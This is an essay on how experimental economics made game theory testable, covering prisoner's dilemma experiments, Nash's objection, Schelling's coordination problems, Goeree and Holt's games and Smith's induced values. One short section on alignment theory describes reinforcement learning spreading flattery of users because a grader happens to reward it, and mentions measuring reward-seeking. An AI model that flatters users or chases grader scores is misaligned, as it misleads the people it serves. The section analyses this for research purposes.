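# How experimental economics made game theory testable, and what that suggests for testing AI alignment theory

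## What game theory predicts and why economists began to test it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its founding text is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The players in that book are ideally rational, but the mathematics can't show whether real people are. Starting in 1950, a few mathematicians and economists tested this by having people play the games, usually for small sums of money, and comparing their choices with the theory. Experimental economics grew largely out of that work. Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have recently begun to write their own mathematical theories and look for ways to test them.

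### A prisoner's dilemma with numbers

In game theory, a game is a formal description of the players, the actions open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, conventionally called Row and Column, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. They choose at the same time and without talking. The table gives the payoffs, with Row's first.

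| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Row defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Suppose each player cares only about their own dollars. If Column cooperates, Row gets $3 by cooperating and $5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defecting pays Row more either way, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get $1 each, although they would have gotten $3 each if both had cooperated.

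Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain $2 by defecting. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept around 1950. His definition does not require an equilibrium to be good for anyone, and it leaves open how players would reach one.

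In the game above, a strategy is a choice of one action. In longer games, it must cover every situation that might come up. Nash called it "a complete program of action" in a comment reprinted in Roth (1993), *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The difference matters once threats are possible. For example, the game above could have a second stage in which Column, after both players have seen the result, may spend $1 of his own to take $3 from Row. Column tells Row that he will defect, and that he will punish her if she defects too. Row would then earn $0 by cooperating but lose $2 by defecting, since she would earn $1 and have $3 taken away. So she cooperates, and Column collects $5 without paying for the punishment. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

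This equilibrium is odd, though, because Column would have no reason to carry out the threat. Once Row has defected, punishing her costs him $1 and gains him nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one when play starts from any later point in the game, so it doesn't depend on threats that a player wouldn't carry out. In the only such equilibrium of the two-stage game, both players defect and Column keeps his dollar.

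Some games have no equilibrium in single actions. Suppose Row and Column each show heads or tails, with Row winning $1 from Column if the coins match and Column winning $1 from Row if they differ. Whatever the pair of choices, the loser would rather have switched. In equilibrium, the players must therefore use mixed strategies, choosing among actions with set probabilities. If Row shows heads with probability *p*, Column wins 2*p* − 1 dollars on average by showing tails and 1 − 2*p* by showing heads. Unless *p* is one half, one of these amounts is larger, so Column will always choose the action that yields it, and Row will then want to change. The same reasoning applies to Column's probability, so both must show heads half the time. Such a prediction is about how often players choose each action, so a single play cannot contradict it.

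That calculation averaged dollars, but people often care about more than the average. Many would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory accounts for such choices. They showed that if a person's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Someone whose utilities are 0 for $0, 0.6 for $40 and 1 for $100 would take the sure $40, because its utility of 0.6 exceeds the gamble's average of 0.5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The payoffs in a game are utilities, so the table above describes a prisoner's dilemma only for players whose utilities rank the outcomes as the dollars do. Someone who would feel wretched about taking $5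 from a cooperator may be playing a different game.

### The belief that economics could not experiment

Most economists believed that economics could not have experiments. *Experimental economics, history of*, Guala's entry in the New Palgrave dictionary, traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1836 that an investigator can neither control the important economic variables nor change one cause at a time while holding background conditions constant. Mill proposed instead to reason from introspection about what an idealised economic man would do.

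In 1948 the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin wrote that it was "a commonplace" that economists could not run experiments. Real-life data, he argued, mix many influences, which statistics can separate only in small part, and nobody can rebuild people, firms, markets and governments in a laboratory to hold the unwanted influences constant. He then proposed to make "a very tiny breach in this position". He gave each buyer in a mock market a private price above which buying would lose money, gave each seller a price below which selling would, and let them haggle over single units. Because he had set those prices himself, he knew the supply and demand curves exactly and could work out the price and number of trades that the standard theory of competition predicted. Roth reports that people traded more units than predicted in 42 of 46 such markets and the predicted number in the other four.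 The average price was below the predicted one in 39 of the markets. Chamberlin also corrected a claim in his 1933 book because of one observation. The profits were hypothetical, and according to Guala hardly anyone at the time, including Chamberlin, attached much scientific value to the exercise.

Milton Friedman, of the University of Chicago, gave the old belief a more careful form. Social scientists "can seldom test particular predictions" by experiments designed to remove the main disturbances, Friedman wrote in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted 1966), and must generally rely on the "experiments" that happen to occur. He did not think this set economics apart from physics. Astronomers cannot experiment either, no experiment controls everything, and ordinary experience sometimes settles a question (his example was inflation following a large increase in the quantity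 of money). But he thought the lack of controlled experiments made progress slower and agreement harder, because interpreting uncontrolled evidence takes long chains of argument that seldom convince, so failed hypotheses keep coming back. He also thought the difficulty of testing encouraged economists to retreat into purely formal analysis, where a theorem can be correct without predicting anything.

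The belief that economists could not run controlled experiments persisted after they had begun running them. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, quotes Joan Robinson denying in 1977 that economists could use such experiments, and Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus likening economists in 1985 to astronomers and meteorologists, who must largely be content to observe. A year later, Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, described laboratory work as a well-established part of the economic literature, though only within the previous ten years. In 2002, Vernon Smith received the Nobel prize in economics for establishing laboratory experiments as a tool.

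### Theories precise enough to build

Alvin Roth, a game theorist who also ran experiments, argues that the change began when it did because game theory gave economists models that suited laboratory testing and sometimes needed it. To model a game, a theorist has to specify who can do what and in which order, what each player knows when choosing, and what each player wants. An experimenter can use that specification to set up the game in a laboratory. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the experimenter needs only two people who cannot see each other, two buttons and a printed table of payoffs.

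The rules are the easiest part of a game to build, since the experimenter can enforce them. Information takes more care, but the experimenter decides what the instructions reveal. Sidney Siegel, a psychologist, and Lawrence Fouraker, an economist, used this control in a 1960 study of a single seller bargaining with a single buyer over price and quantity. They noted that such dealings are common but leave few records usable for testing a theory, so they produced their own data under three arrangements. Either each bargainer saw only their own profit table, one bargainer saw both tables, or both bargainers did. The more the bargainers knew, the more often they agreed on a quantity that maximized their joint profit, and the more often they chose a price that gave them equal profits.

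Preferences are harder to control, because experimenters can't assign them through written instructions. Economists usually dealt with this by paying subjects according to their choices. Some theories still seemed impossible to test. Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining predicts how two people will divide something based on their utility functions, which reflect their willingness to take risks. It assumes that each person knows the other's utility function. No one can observe these functions outside a laboratory, and according to Roth's 1986 article, theorists often regarded such "complete information" as an idealisation that nothing concrete could match.

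Roth and Malouf tested Nash's bargaining theory in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each bargainer would win either a large prize or a small one, and one who secured 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of the large prize. Because the scale of utility is arbitrary, we can set the utility of each player's small prize to 0 and large prize to 1. A player's expected utility then equals their share of the tickets, whatever their attitude to risk, and both players can see how the tickets are divided. Nash's theory therefore predicts that the bargainers will split the tickets equally whatever the prizes are worth, and that knowing each other's prizes will make no difference.

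When each player knew only their own prize, or when the prizes were equal, agreements clustered tightly around an equal split of the tickets. This only weakly supports the theory, since players who simply liked equal shares would have agreed to the same split. When the prizes differed and both players knew it, agreements fell into two clusters, one at equal tickets and one at the split that gave both players the same average winnings. In a follow-up with prizes of $20 and $5, Roth and Murnighan varied what each player knew about the prizes. The second cluster, with 20% of the tickets going to the $20 player, appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes, although the theory implies that this knowledge should not affect the agreement.

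Roth's explanation is incomplete. Chamberlin's market needed no game theory, and Roth grants that it could have been run before 1944. Guala points out that Vernon Smith, who adapted Chamberlin's design, did not come to experiments from game theory either. Guala also points to other causes, including the large American investment in science during the 1940s and 1950s and a broader turn in economics towards studying models as objects in their own right. In Roth's favour, experiments on consumer demand from the early 1930s founded no lasting tradition. The case for game theory's influence is strongest for experiments on how people respond to one another.

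Some of the early experimenters were game theorists themselves. At Princeton in the 1940s and 1950s, mathematicians commonly played out game-theoretic puzzles, partly to check their intuitions. In 1952 the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a meeting on experiments in decision-making in Santa Monica, near the RAND Corporation, the Air Force think-tank where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had run the first prisoner's dilemma experiment two years before. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering wrote one of the experimental papers from that meeting. They had people bargain in games of several players without knowing who their opponents were, and allowed only a few kinds of bid and reply. No one yet knew how to write a theory of unlimited haggling, so they restricted it to a form that a theory could cover. They found mixed support for the hypotheses they tested.

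Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, used experiments to show theorists what their abstractions left out. In 1957 he asked people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner they could not talk to. If their claims added up to more than $100, both would get nothing. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50. Fairness might explain that result, so he added a problem where it could not easily explain the answers. Three players, labelled A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. They would win prizes only if all three orders matched, with the largest prize going to the player whose letter came first. Alphabetical order favours A, yet 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote it down, along with 9 of 12 A's. Players could coordinate on that order because it was prominent, even though nothing in the payoffs singled it out.

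Martin Shubik worked on simulation and "gaming" in the same years. Reinhard Selten had trained in mathematics and economics and taken some courses in experimental psychology. By 1959 he was running market experiments with Heinz Sauermann in Frankfurt. Selten later introduced subgame perfection, which, according to Guala, he conceived during a larger experimental project.

### Formal claims about AI systems

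A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Developers then train it further to make it useful, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning: the model produces many outputs, and the training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The process that scores the outputs is called the grader. It may be a second model, a program that checks a sum, or a score built from people's ratings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes this training as continuously optimising a model to produce what the grader scores highly. Those outputs may not be what the developers wanted.

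Formal alignment theory consists of mathematical claims about when an AI system will or will not pursue what its developers intend. For example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a grader that checks only correctness passes 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others. If a round of training scales each answer's probability in proportion to its reward, flattery rises from 50% of answers to 60%. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives that rise as the covariance between having the trait and relative success, and the paper derives a version of it for language models. In the models Soubki and colleagues trained, its estimates closely tracked the measured changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science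 of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that most argument about which traits training favours is still qualitative, and offers measurement as a common ground for testing it. Anyone testing such a formula has to choose a case in which it could turn out wrong, make sure that the rewards are the ones it assumes, and decide what to blame when the measurements don't match its predictions. Experimental economists have faced the same decisions with human players since 1950, and they have left a detailed record of their mistakes.

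## Choosing a game in which the theory can fail

Most games are poor tests of game theory. In some, nearly any behavior is consistent with the theory. In others, the theory predicts what people would have done anyway for other reasons. A good test needs a game for which the theory makes a definite prediction and a rival account makes a different one. It also helps if the game is simple, because the choices of a subject who has misunderstood the rules can't refute the theory.

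### A hundred plays at RAND

Flood and Dresher built such a game in January 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium in games where they could not make binding agreements and where one player's gain was not always the other's loss. They doubted that people would. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports that they ran their experiment the same day they heard of Nash's proof that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium.

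Their game is a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. The amounts below are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting earns Row half a cent more than cooperating if Column cooperates, and one cent more if Column defects. Column gains one cent by defecting if Row cooperates, and one and a half cents if Row defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would earn more if both cooperated. Roth notes that Flood and Dresher expected the game to be a demanding test because players who found a way to cooperate would profit from leaving the equilibrium.

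One pair of players, both colleagues of the experimenters, played the game 100 times, communicating nothing but their choices. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma* identifies them as the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams of RAND. The table compares their earnings with the two obvious benchmarks.

| Over 100 plays | Row earns | Column earns |
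|---|---|---|
| Both always defect (equilibrium) | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Both always cooperate | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Observed | $0.40 | $0.65 |

Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Those counts and the players' earnings show that both cooperated in 60 plays, both defected in 14, Row alone defected in 18, and Column alone defected in 8. The players' logs show that Row started out expecting both of them to defect, while Column saw early that cooperation would pay. After about ten plays they were mostly cooperating, but Row disliked earning less than Column and occasionally defected, and Column retaliated on the next play. "The stinker," Column wrote after one of Row's defections. Both cooperated from play 83 to play 98. Row defected on play 99, and both defected on play 100.

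Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They preferred a "split-the-difference" principle, which Flood's 1958 paper *Some Experimental Games* proposes as an addition to the usual theory, to determine the exact price in an ordinary bargain such as the sale of a used car. The evidence against equilibrium is good, at least for this pair, because the equilibrium of the 100 plays contains no cooperation. The evidence for splitting the difference is weaker, because Row got 80% of the way from the equilibrium earnings to the cooperative ones and Column only 30%. McKinney and Roth, in *Experimental Economics*, conclude that behaviour departed from the equilibrium, but that the experiment still supported the theory's claim that individual incentives can make the gains from cooperation hard to achieve.

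### Nash's objection

Nash read a draft and objected that Flood and Dresher had not tested what they thought they had. He wrote that their subjects had played "one large multimove game" rather than 100 separate prisoner's dilemmas. In a single play, the other player has no chance to retaliate, but in a series of 100 they can punish a defection on play 20 by defecting on play 21, so even a purely selfish player may have reason to cooperate on play 20.

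Nash granted that the only exact equilibrium was still for both to defect throughout. On play 100 there is no later play to influence, so both defect. Nothing that happens on play 99 can then affect play 100, so both defect on play 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first play. But he did not think people could reason through a chain that long. He pointed to another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. In the 100-play game these are "very nearly at equilibrium". A player facing such an opponent does best by defecting on the last play only, which gains Row half a cent over the whole game and Column one cent. If the players do not know when the game will end, the two strategies can form an exact equilibrium. With the payoffs above, they do so as long as each play has at least a two-thirds chance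 of being followed by another.

Nash therefore thought one should expect long cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". That is close to what happened, though he had seen the results before he wrote it. But he was surprised by how much money the players had wasted along the way. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. He suggested a different experiment, in which players would rotate among opponents and learn nothing about the others' choices until all the trials were over.

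Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment in their report, thanked him for it, and added that they "would not change our interpretation". Nash was right that the experiment cannot show what people do in a single prisoner's dilemma. But if the theory is that people play an equilibrium of whatever game they are actually in, then it failed here by his own account, because the game they were in had only one equilibrium outcome. If near-equilibria also count, as his defence requires, the theory permits both constant defection and almost constant cooperation, and hardly any result from a long game could contradict it. It is also unclear whether the length of the backward argument fully explains the result. The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments on the same game at about the same time, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored"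 subjects behaved as that argument implies.

### Removing the obvious answer

In 1954 Nash also published a bargaining experiment with Kalisch, Milnor and Nering. They restricted haggling, so their results concern the restricted procedure and may not carry over to ordinary negotiation. Without the restrictions, though, there would have been no prediction to test.

They ended with two pieces of advice for later experimenters. The first, which followed from Nash's objection, was to avoid keeping the same players together, because they tend to treat a run of plays as one play of "a more complicated game". Later experimenters mostly did this by giving subjects new partners for each round. The second was to use an unsymmetrical game, so that there would be "no obviously fair method" of settling it. Roth points out that no theory recommended this. The four had seen that people in identical positions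 often agree on equal shares. In a symmetrical game, an equal split is therefore weak evidence for a theory that predicts it, as in Roth and Malouf's games with equal prizes.

An asymmetric game can make the fair choice differ from the equilibrium choice, so that the experimenter can tell which one people are making. People still care about fairness in such games. The Flood–Dresher game was asymmetric, and Row's irritation at earning half of what Column earned seems to have caused many of the defections.

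Adding a second task is another way to distinguish between two explanations, as Schelling's questionnaire experiments show. The $50 claims in his $100 problem could reflect either fairness or the prominence of an even split. In the letter-ordering problem, only prominence predicts a choice. Any order the three players agree on gives one of them $3, one $2 and one $1, so a wish for equal shares gives no reason to prefer one order to another. Most players still wrote down alphabetical order. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) reports that five of the seven who did not had picked an order that was worse for themselves, so most of them were not trying to win a bigger prize.

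He got a similar result when two players, A and B, had to name heads or tails and won only if they matched. Heads paid A $3 and B $2, and tails paid A $2 and B $3. Neither outcome was fairer here either, and if all the players had chosen the side that paid them $3, nobody would have won anything. But 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads.

A second task does not always separate the explanations, however. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and each would owe the full $25 if their offers fell short. Strategically, this is the $100 problem with a smaller sum, because each player can be thought of as paying $25 and then claiming part of a $25 refund. But five of the six respondents with the higher income and seven of the ten with the lower one chose to split the tax $15 and $10, in proportion to income, rather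 than evenly. Schelling attributed this to the power of suggestion, since the question stated the incomes. Fairness could explain it just as well, because many people think a proportional tax is fair. The result shows that a detail with no effect on the payoffs can change behaviour, but it doesn't show why. Schelling's respondents were also an "unscientific sample", by his own description, and were answering hypothetical questions.

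### Changing one number

A comparative-static prediction is about how behaviour changes, or stays the same, when one feature of the game changes. Roth and Malouf's lottery bargaining experiment tested the prediction that bargainers' knowledge of each other's prizes would make no difference, and found that it did. Such predictions are harder to satisfy by luck. Subjects may favour the first option on the page, prefer equal shares, or misread part of the instructions, and any of these habits could push a single result onto the predicted value or away from it. If the experimenter runs two versions that differ in one number, the habits are present in both and cannot easily explain a difference between them. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, a guide to laboratory design, points out that subjects always play a particular game for money, not the theory's abstract game, so altruism or complexity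 may affect what they do. She adds that experimenters can build a comparison case in which a given influence is missing, whereas other economists have to estimate it.

Goeree and Holt did this with ten kinds of game. Their subjects were economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who came in groups of ten and received $6 for arriving on time plus whatever they earned. Each subject played each test game only once, which answers Nash's objection because nobody can retaliate in a game that is already over. But it also means nobody can learn, so an odd result might just be confusion. To guard against this, Goeree and Holt first had the subjects practise a different game for ten rounds with changing partners. They also used at least two versions of every test game, including one in which people did behave as the theory predicts, which would be unlikely if they had not understood the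 rules.

One of the games is a variant of matching pennies, the earlier heads-or-tails game in which Row wins by matching Column. Payoffs are in cents, and Goeree and Holt varied the amount *x*.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *x*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

For any *x* above 40, the only equilibrium is again in mixed strategies. Say Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column then earns on average

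- 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*) from Left, and
- 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from Right.

As before, the two must be equal in equilibrium, so *p* = ½. The amount *x* does not appear in the calculation because it is Row's money and Column doesn't care about it.

If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns *xq* + 40(1 − *q*) from Top and 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) from Bottom. Setting these equal gives *xq* = 40, so *q* = 40/*x*. Foster (2026) tests language models on the same game in *Do Language Models Mix?* and gives the general rule that if the prize is *k* times the smallest payoff, Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*.

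Under the theory, raising Row's prize for Top from 80 cents to $3.20 should change Column's choices but not Row's, which most people would not guess. The table compares the predictions with what the subjects did.

| Row's prize *x* | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
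| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The first line fits the theory as closely as possible, since 48% is the nearest to half that 25 players in each role can produce. But people who chose without thinking would also have come out near half, so the other two lines are more informative. In those, Row's choices swung from one extreme to the other when they should not have moved. Column's choices moved roughly as predicted, but this is weak evidence for equilibrium, because a Column player who simply expected Row to go for the $3.20 would also have avoided Left.

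The Row players had good reason to choose Top. With 16% of Column players choosing Left, Top earned about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. The mistake, if there was one, was the theory's assumption that Column players would choose Left exactly 12.5% of the time. Quantal response equilibrium, a later theory in which players make errors but tend to avoid costly ones, starts from this kind of observation. Experience does not seem to remove the anomaly, since Jack Ochs found it when subjects played a similar game repeatedly.

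The traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, allows an even simpler comparison. Two players each name a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Each receives the lower amount, and then whoever named the higher one pays *R* cents to the other. In Basu's story, two travellers claim compensation from an airline for identical lost antiques.

As long as *R* is more than 1, a player earns more by claiming slightly less than the other player than by matching them. Against a claim of 300, a claim of 299 earns 299 + *R*, which is more than the 300 from matching. So 300 is never the best reply, and a rational player will not claim it. Once 300 is ruled out, 299 is never a best reply either. The elimination continues down to 180, which is the only equilibrium and the only choice that survives this reasoning. The equilibrium is the same whether *R* is 5 or 180.

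Fifty subjects made a choice at each value, with other games in between. When *R* was 180, close to 80% of them claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When *R* was 5, about the same share claimed 300, the opposite end of the range, and the average was 280. If both players are at 300 and *R* is 5, undercutting by a cent gains only 4 cents, so hardly anyone bothers to do it. If *R* is 180, undercutting gains $1.79, and a player who is undercut loses heavily. Subjects responded to the size of these gains and losses, which doesn't affect the theory's prediction.

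An earlier experiment by Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and Holt summarise, makes it unlikely that the subjects with a small *R* just hadn't worked out the equilibrium yet. Subjects in that experiment played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim between 80 and 200. With *R* at 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over the first five rounds, away from the equilibrium of 80, and was 195 in the last three. The average at the end was 85 with *R* at 50, and 81 with *R* at 80.

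### Games that cannot decide the question

Some games cannot test equilibrium because too many outcomes qualify. In Schelling's $100 problem, any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are a Nash equilibrium, so every claim from nothing to the full amount is part of one. In his letter-ordering problem, three players each choose one of six orders, and 126 of the 216 possible combinations are equilibria. These are the six in which all three orders match and the 120 in which all three differ, where no player can bring about a match alone. Changing a payoff may not make such a game a better test. Goeree and Holt ran a game in which two players each choose how much effort to make. Over a range of effort costs, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it. Raising the cost within that range made people cut their effort sharply. The theory didn't predict this drop, but the drop doesn't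 contradict it, because both the high and the low effort levels are equilibria. Experiments on such games can show what a theory needs to add without being able to show that it is false.

Even when a prediction looks precise, rival explanations can also fit the result. Claiming 180 in the traveller's dilemma is the equilibrium choice, but it is also the cautious one. With *R* at 180, it guarantees at least $1.80, while any higher claim could leave a player with nothing. A player who wanted only to avoid getting nothing would claim 180 without considering what the other player might think, so caution may explain much of the theory's success in that version. With *R* at 5, caution gives much less reason to claim 180, because a higher claim could leave a player at most five cents short of the guaranteed $1.80.

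The choice of game can determine the result. A researcher who ran only the large *R* could have reported that students play Nash equilibrium, while one who ran only the small *R* could have reported that they don't. Niederle calls the dishonest version of this "g-hacking", in which a researcher tries several games and reports only the one that gives the desired result. Goeree and Holt avoided it by publishing the successes and failures side by side. But they selected each pair to contain one success and one failure, so their ten treasures and ten contradictions give no estimate of how often equilibrium predictions are correct.

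## Paying subjects so that their payoffs are known

When Goeree and Holt raised Row's prize from 80 cents to $3.20, they relied on Row players wanting the money. Game theory takes the players' preferences as given. An experimenter who doesn't know what the subjects want can't tell whether the theory has failed or the subjects were playing a different game. Experimenters deal with this problem by paying subjects for their choices. Vernon Smith set out the assumptions behind this method in papers published in 1976 and 1982.

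### Imaginary hats and coats

In 1930 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to measure one woman's preferences among hats, shoes and overcoats. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how he started from a bundle such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, showed her more than 200 other combinations, and asked which she preferred. From her answers he drew curves joining the combinations she seemed to value equally, ignoring a few answers that did not fit. He assumed that her satisfaction from each good was proportional to the logarithm of its quantity, with a constant for each good. He estimated the three constants from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats. He then used them to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats, and the predictions fitted well.

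But she never received a hat. In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman argued that a subject in her position could not know what she would choose if the goods were real. They thought she would, in good faith, arrange her answers into a system and produce "plausible but spurious results", and they called such responses "valueless". If they were right, the good fit was no evidence for Thurstone's curves, because a person trying to sound consistent would also have produced it.

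Later comparisons of real and imaginary payoffs only partly support the case for paying subjects. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) reviews many of these comparisons. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, subjects chose between safer and riskier lotteries. They became much more cautious when the real prizes were multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect. Across 28 studies of what people would pay for various goods, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35. But in one experiment, people deciding how much of $10 to give to a stranger behaved about the same whether the money was real or imaginary. Hypothetical answers can therefore be useful, but an experimenter who relies on them has to know how far off they are for that kind of choice.

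Rousseas and Hart answered the criticism in 1951 by offering people breakfasts of eggs and bacon, provided they ate everything they chose. Each person made one choice, repeated a month later, so Rousseas and Hart had to piece together curves from different people's choices. In the same year Mosteller and Nogee offered gambles for real money. They estimated a utility curve for each subject from simple gambles, then used it to predict the subject's choices among more complicated ones. Roth reports that they found the predictions weren't as good as they had hoped, but were generally in the right direction.

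Paying subjects has little effect on their choices if every choice pays about the same. Siegel and Fouraker noticed this in their bargaining experiments. In their first payoff tables, quantities slightly above or below the most profitable one paid almost as much, and the agreements scattered around it. They guessed that the bargainers hadn't thought the last bit of profit was worth the risk of more haggling. If so, making the differences in profit larger should reduce the scatter. Siegel and Fouraker drew up new tables with larger differences and found much less scatter.

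### Inducing a demand curve

Smith started from the idea that an experimenter can give subjects a reason to want something instead of having to discover what they already want. Promising to buy back a worthless token at a stated price gives the token an induced value. Smith (1980) points out in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* that a company share works similarly, since it is valuable only because of what its holder may claim.

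Say the experimenter will pay Ann $5 for her first token, $4 for her second, $3 for her third and $2 for her fourth. If tokens cost $3.50 each, Ann makes $1.50 on the first and 50 cents on the second, but would lose 50 cents on the third. So she buys two. Ben's redemption schedule pays $4.50, $3.25 and $2.25. The experimenter can work out how many tokens each will buy at any price and add up the numbers to get the market's demand curve.

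| Price | Ann buys | Ben buys | Market demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $4.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $3.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $2.50 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Smith's general derivation shows why the experimenter needs to know so little about Ann. Let *R*(*q*) be the total she receives for *q* tokens, *p* the price, and *U* her utility for money. She chooses *q* to maximise *U*[*R*(*q*) − *pq*]. If tokens are divisible, the slope of this expression is zero at the best quantity:

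*U*′ × [*R*′(*q*) − *p*] = 0

As long as she prefers more money to less, *U*′ is positive, so *R*′(*q*) must equal *p*, meaning she buys until the next token would bring in exactly what it costs. This condition doesn't include her utility function, so how much she likes money doesn't affect how many tokens she buys.

This reasoning depends on four conditions that Healy (2026) lists in *ExpEcon Methods*, drawing on Smith's 1982 paper. One of them, nonsatiation, is that subjects always prefer more of the reward to less. Money rarely violates this condition, but Rousseas and Hart's breakfasts probably did, since someone who has to finish every egg may prefer three eggs to six.

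Saliency means that the reward depends on the subject's actions, by a rule the subject understands. A fee for showing up is not salient. The $6 that Goeree and Holt paid for arriving on time may have encouraged students to come, but it gave them no reason to choose one action over another in the experiment.

Dominance means that the reward outweighs the subject's other reasons for choosing one way or another, including boredom and the effort of thinking. If a trader can earn only a cent by following a long series of shouted bids, she may stop listening. Experimenters often pay a small commission on each trade to make up for the boredom and effort. Smith conceded that this cannot give perfect control, because no one can observe how much a subject minds having to think.

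Privacy means that subjects know only their own payoffs and so cannot compare them with anyone else's. Roth and Malouf's bargaining experiment violated this condition when both players knew both prizes, and some pairs then equalised their winnings instead of their lottery tickets. Smith could accept privacy because he was mainly studying markets, where traders seldom know one another's valuations. Privacy is a bigger problem for game theory because many equilibrium predictions assume that the players know each other's payoffs. Anyone testing those predictions has to reveal the payoffs, and subjects may then act on fairness or envy as well as money.

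*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* provides good evidence that induced values work. The experimenters gave coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects and then opened a market. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have been traded, but significantly fewer always were. When subjects traded tokens with induced values, the volume was as predicted. The subjects could evidently use the market, so transaction costs do not explain why they kept the mugs. The result also shows a limit of the method, since researchers who ran only the token market would never have found that people are reluctant to part with things they own.

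### Two changes to Chamberlin's market

Smith first came across induced values as a student at Harvard, when he took part in Chamberlin's classroom market. In 42 of Chamberlin's 46 markets, more units changed hands than the theory of competition predicts. An example with four traders shows how this can happen. Two buyers value a unit at $10 and $6, and two sellers have costs of $4 and $8. At any single price between $6 and $8, only the $10 buyer and the $4 seller want to trade, so the theory predicts one trade. But suppose the $10 buyer meets the $8 seller first and pays $9. The $6 buyer can then pay the $4 seller $5. Two units have changed hands and everyone has made money, but the total gain is $4 instead of the $6 from the single trade.

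Berczi (1979) reports in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* that Chamberlin thought he could explain the high volume but not the low average prices. Plott writes in *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics* that Chamberlin expected the principles of monopolistic competition, the subject of his 1933 book, to describe such markets better than textbook supply and demand.

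Smith recalled that the Harvard students had thought the exercise rather silly. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) quotes his account of lying awake one night in 1955 and deciding that the experiment was a good idea with the wrong trading rules. He thought that if Chamberlin wanted to show that markets do not reach competitive equilibrium, he should have used the rules that gave them the best chance, because a failure under those rules would be more convincing. Chamberlin's traders had walked around the room and haggled in pairs. Smith instead used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers for everyone to hear, and anyone on the other side may accept. He also ran the market for several trading "days", giving each trader the same value or cost every day.

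*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports ten of these experiments. In the first, eleven buyers had values from $3.25 down to $0.75, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six units. No trader knew this, because each saw only their own card. If every buyer had dealt with the seller whose cost matched their value, all eleven pairs could have traded without breaking a rule.

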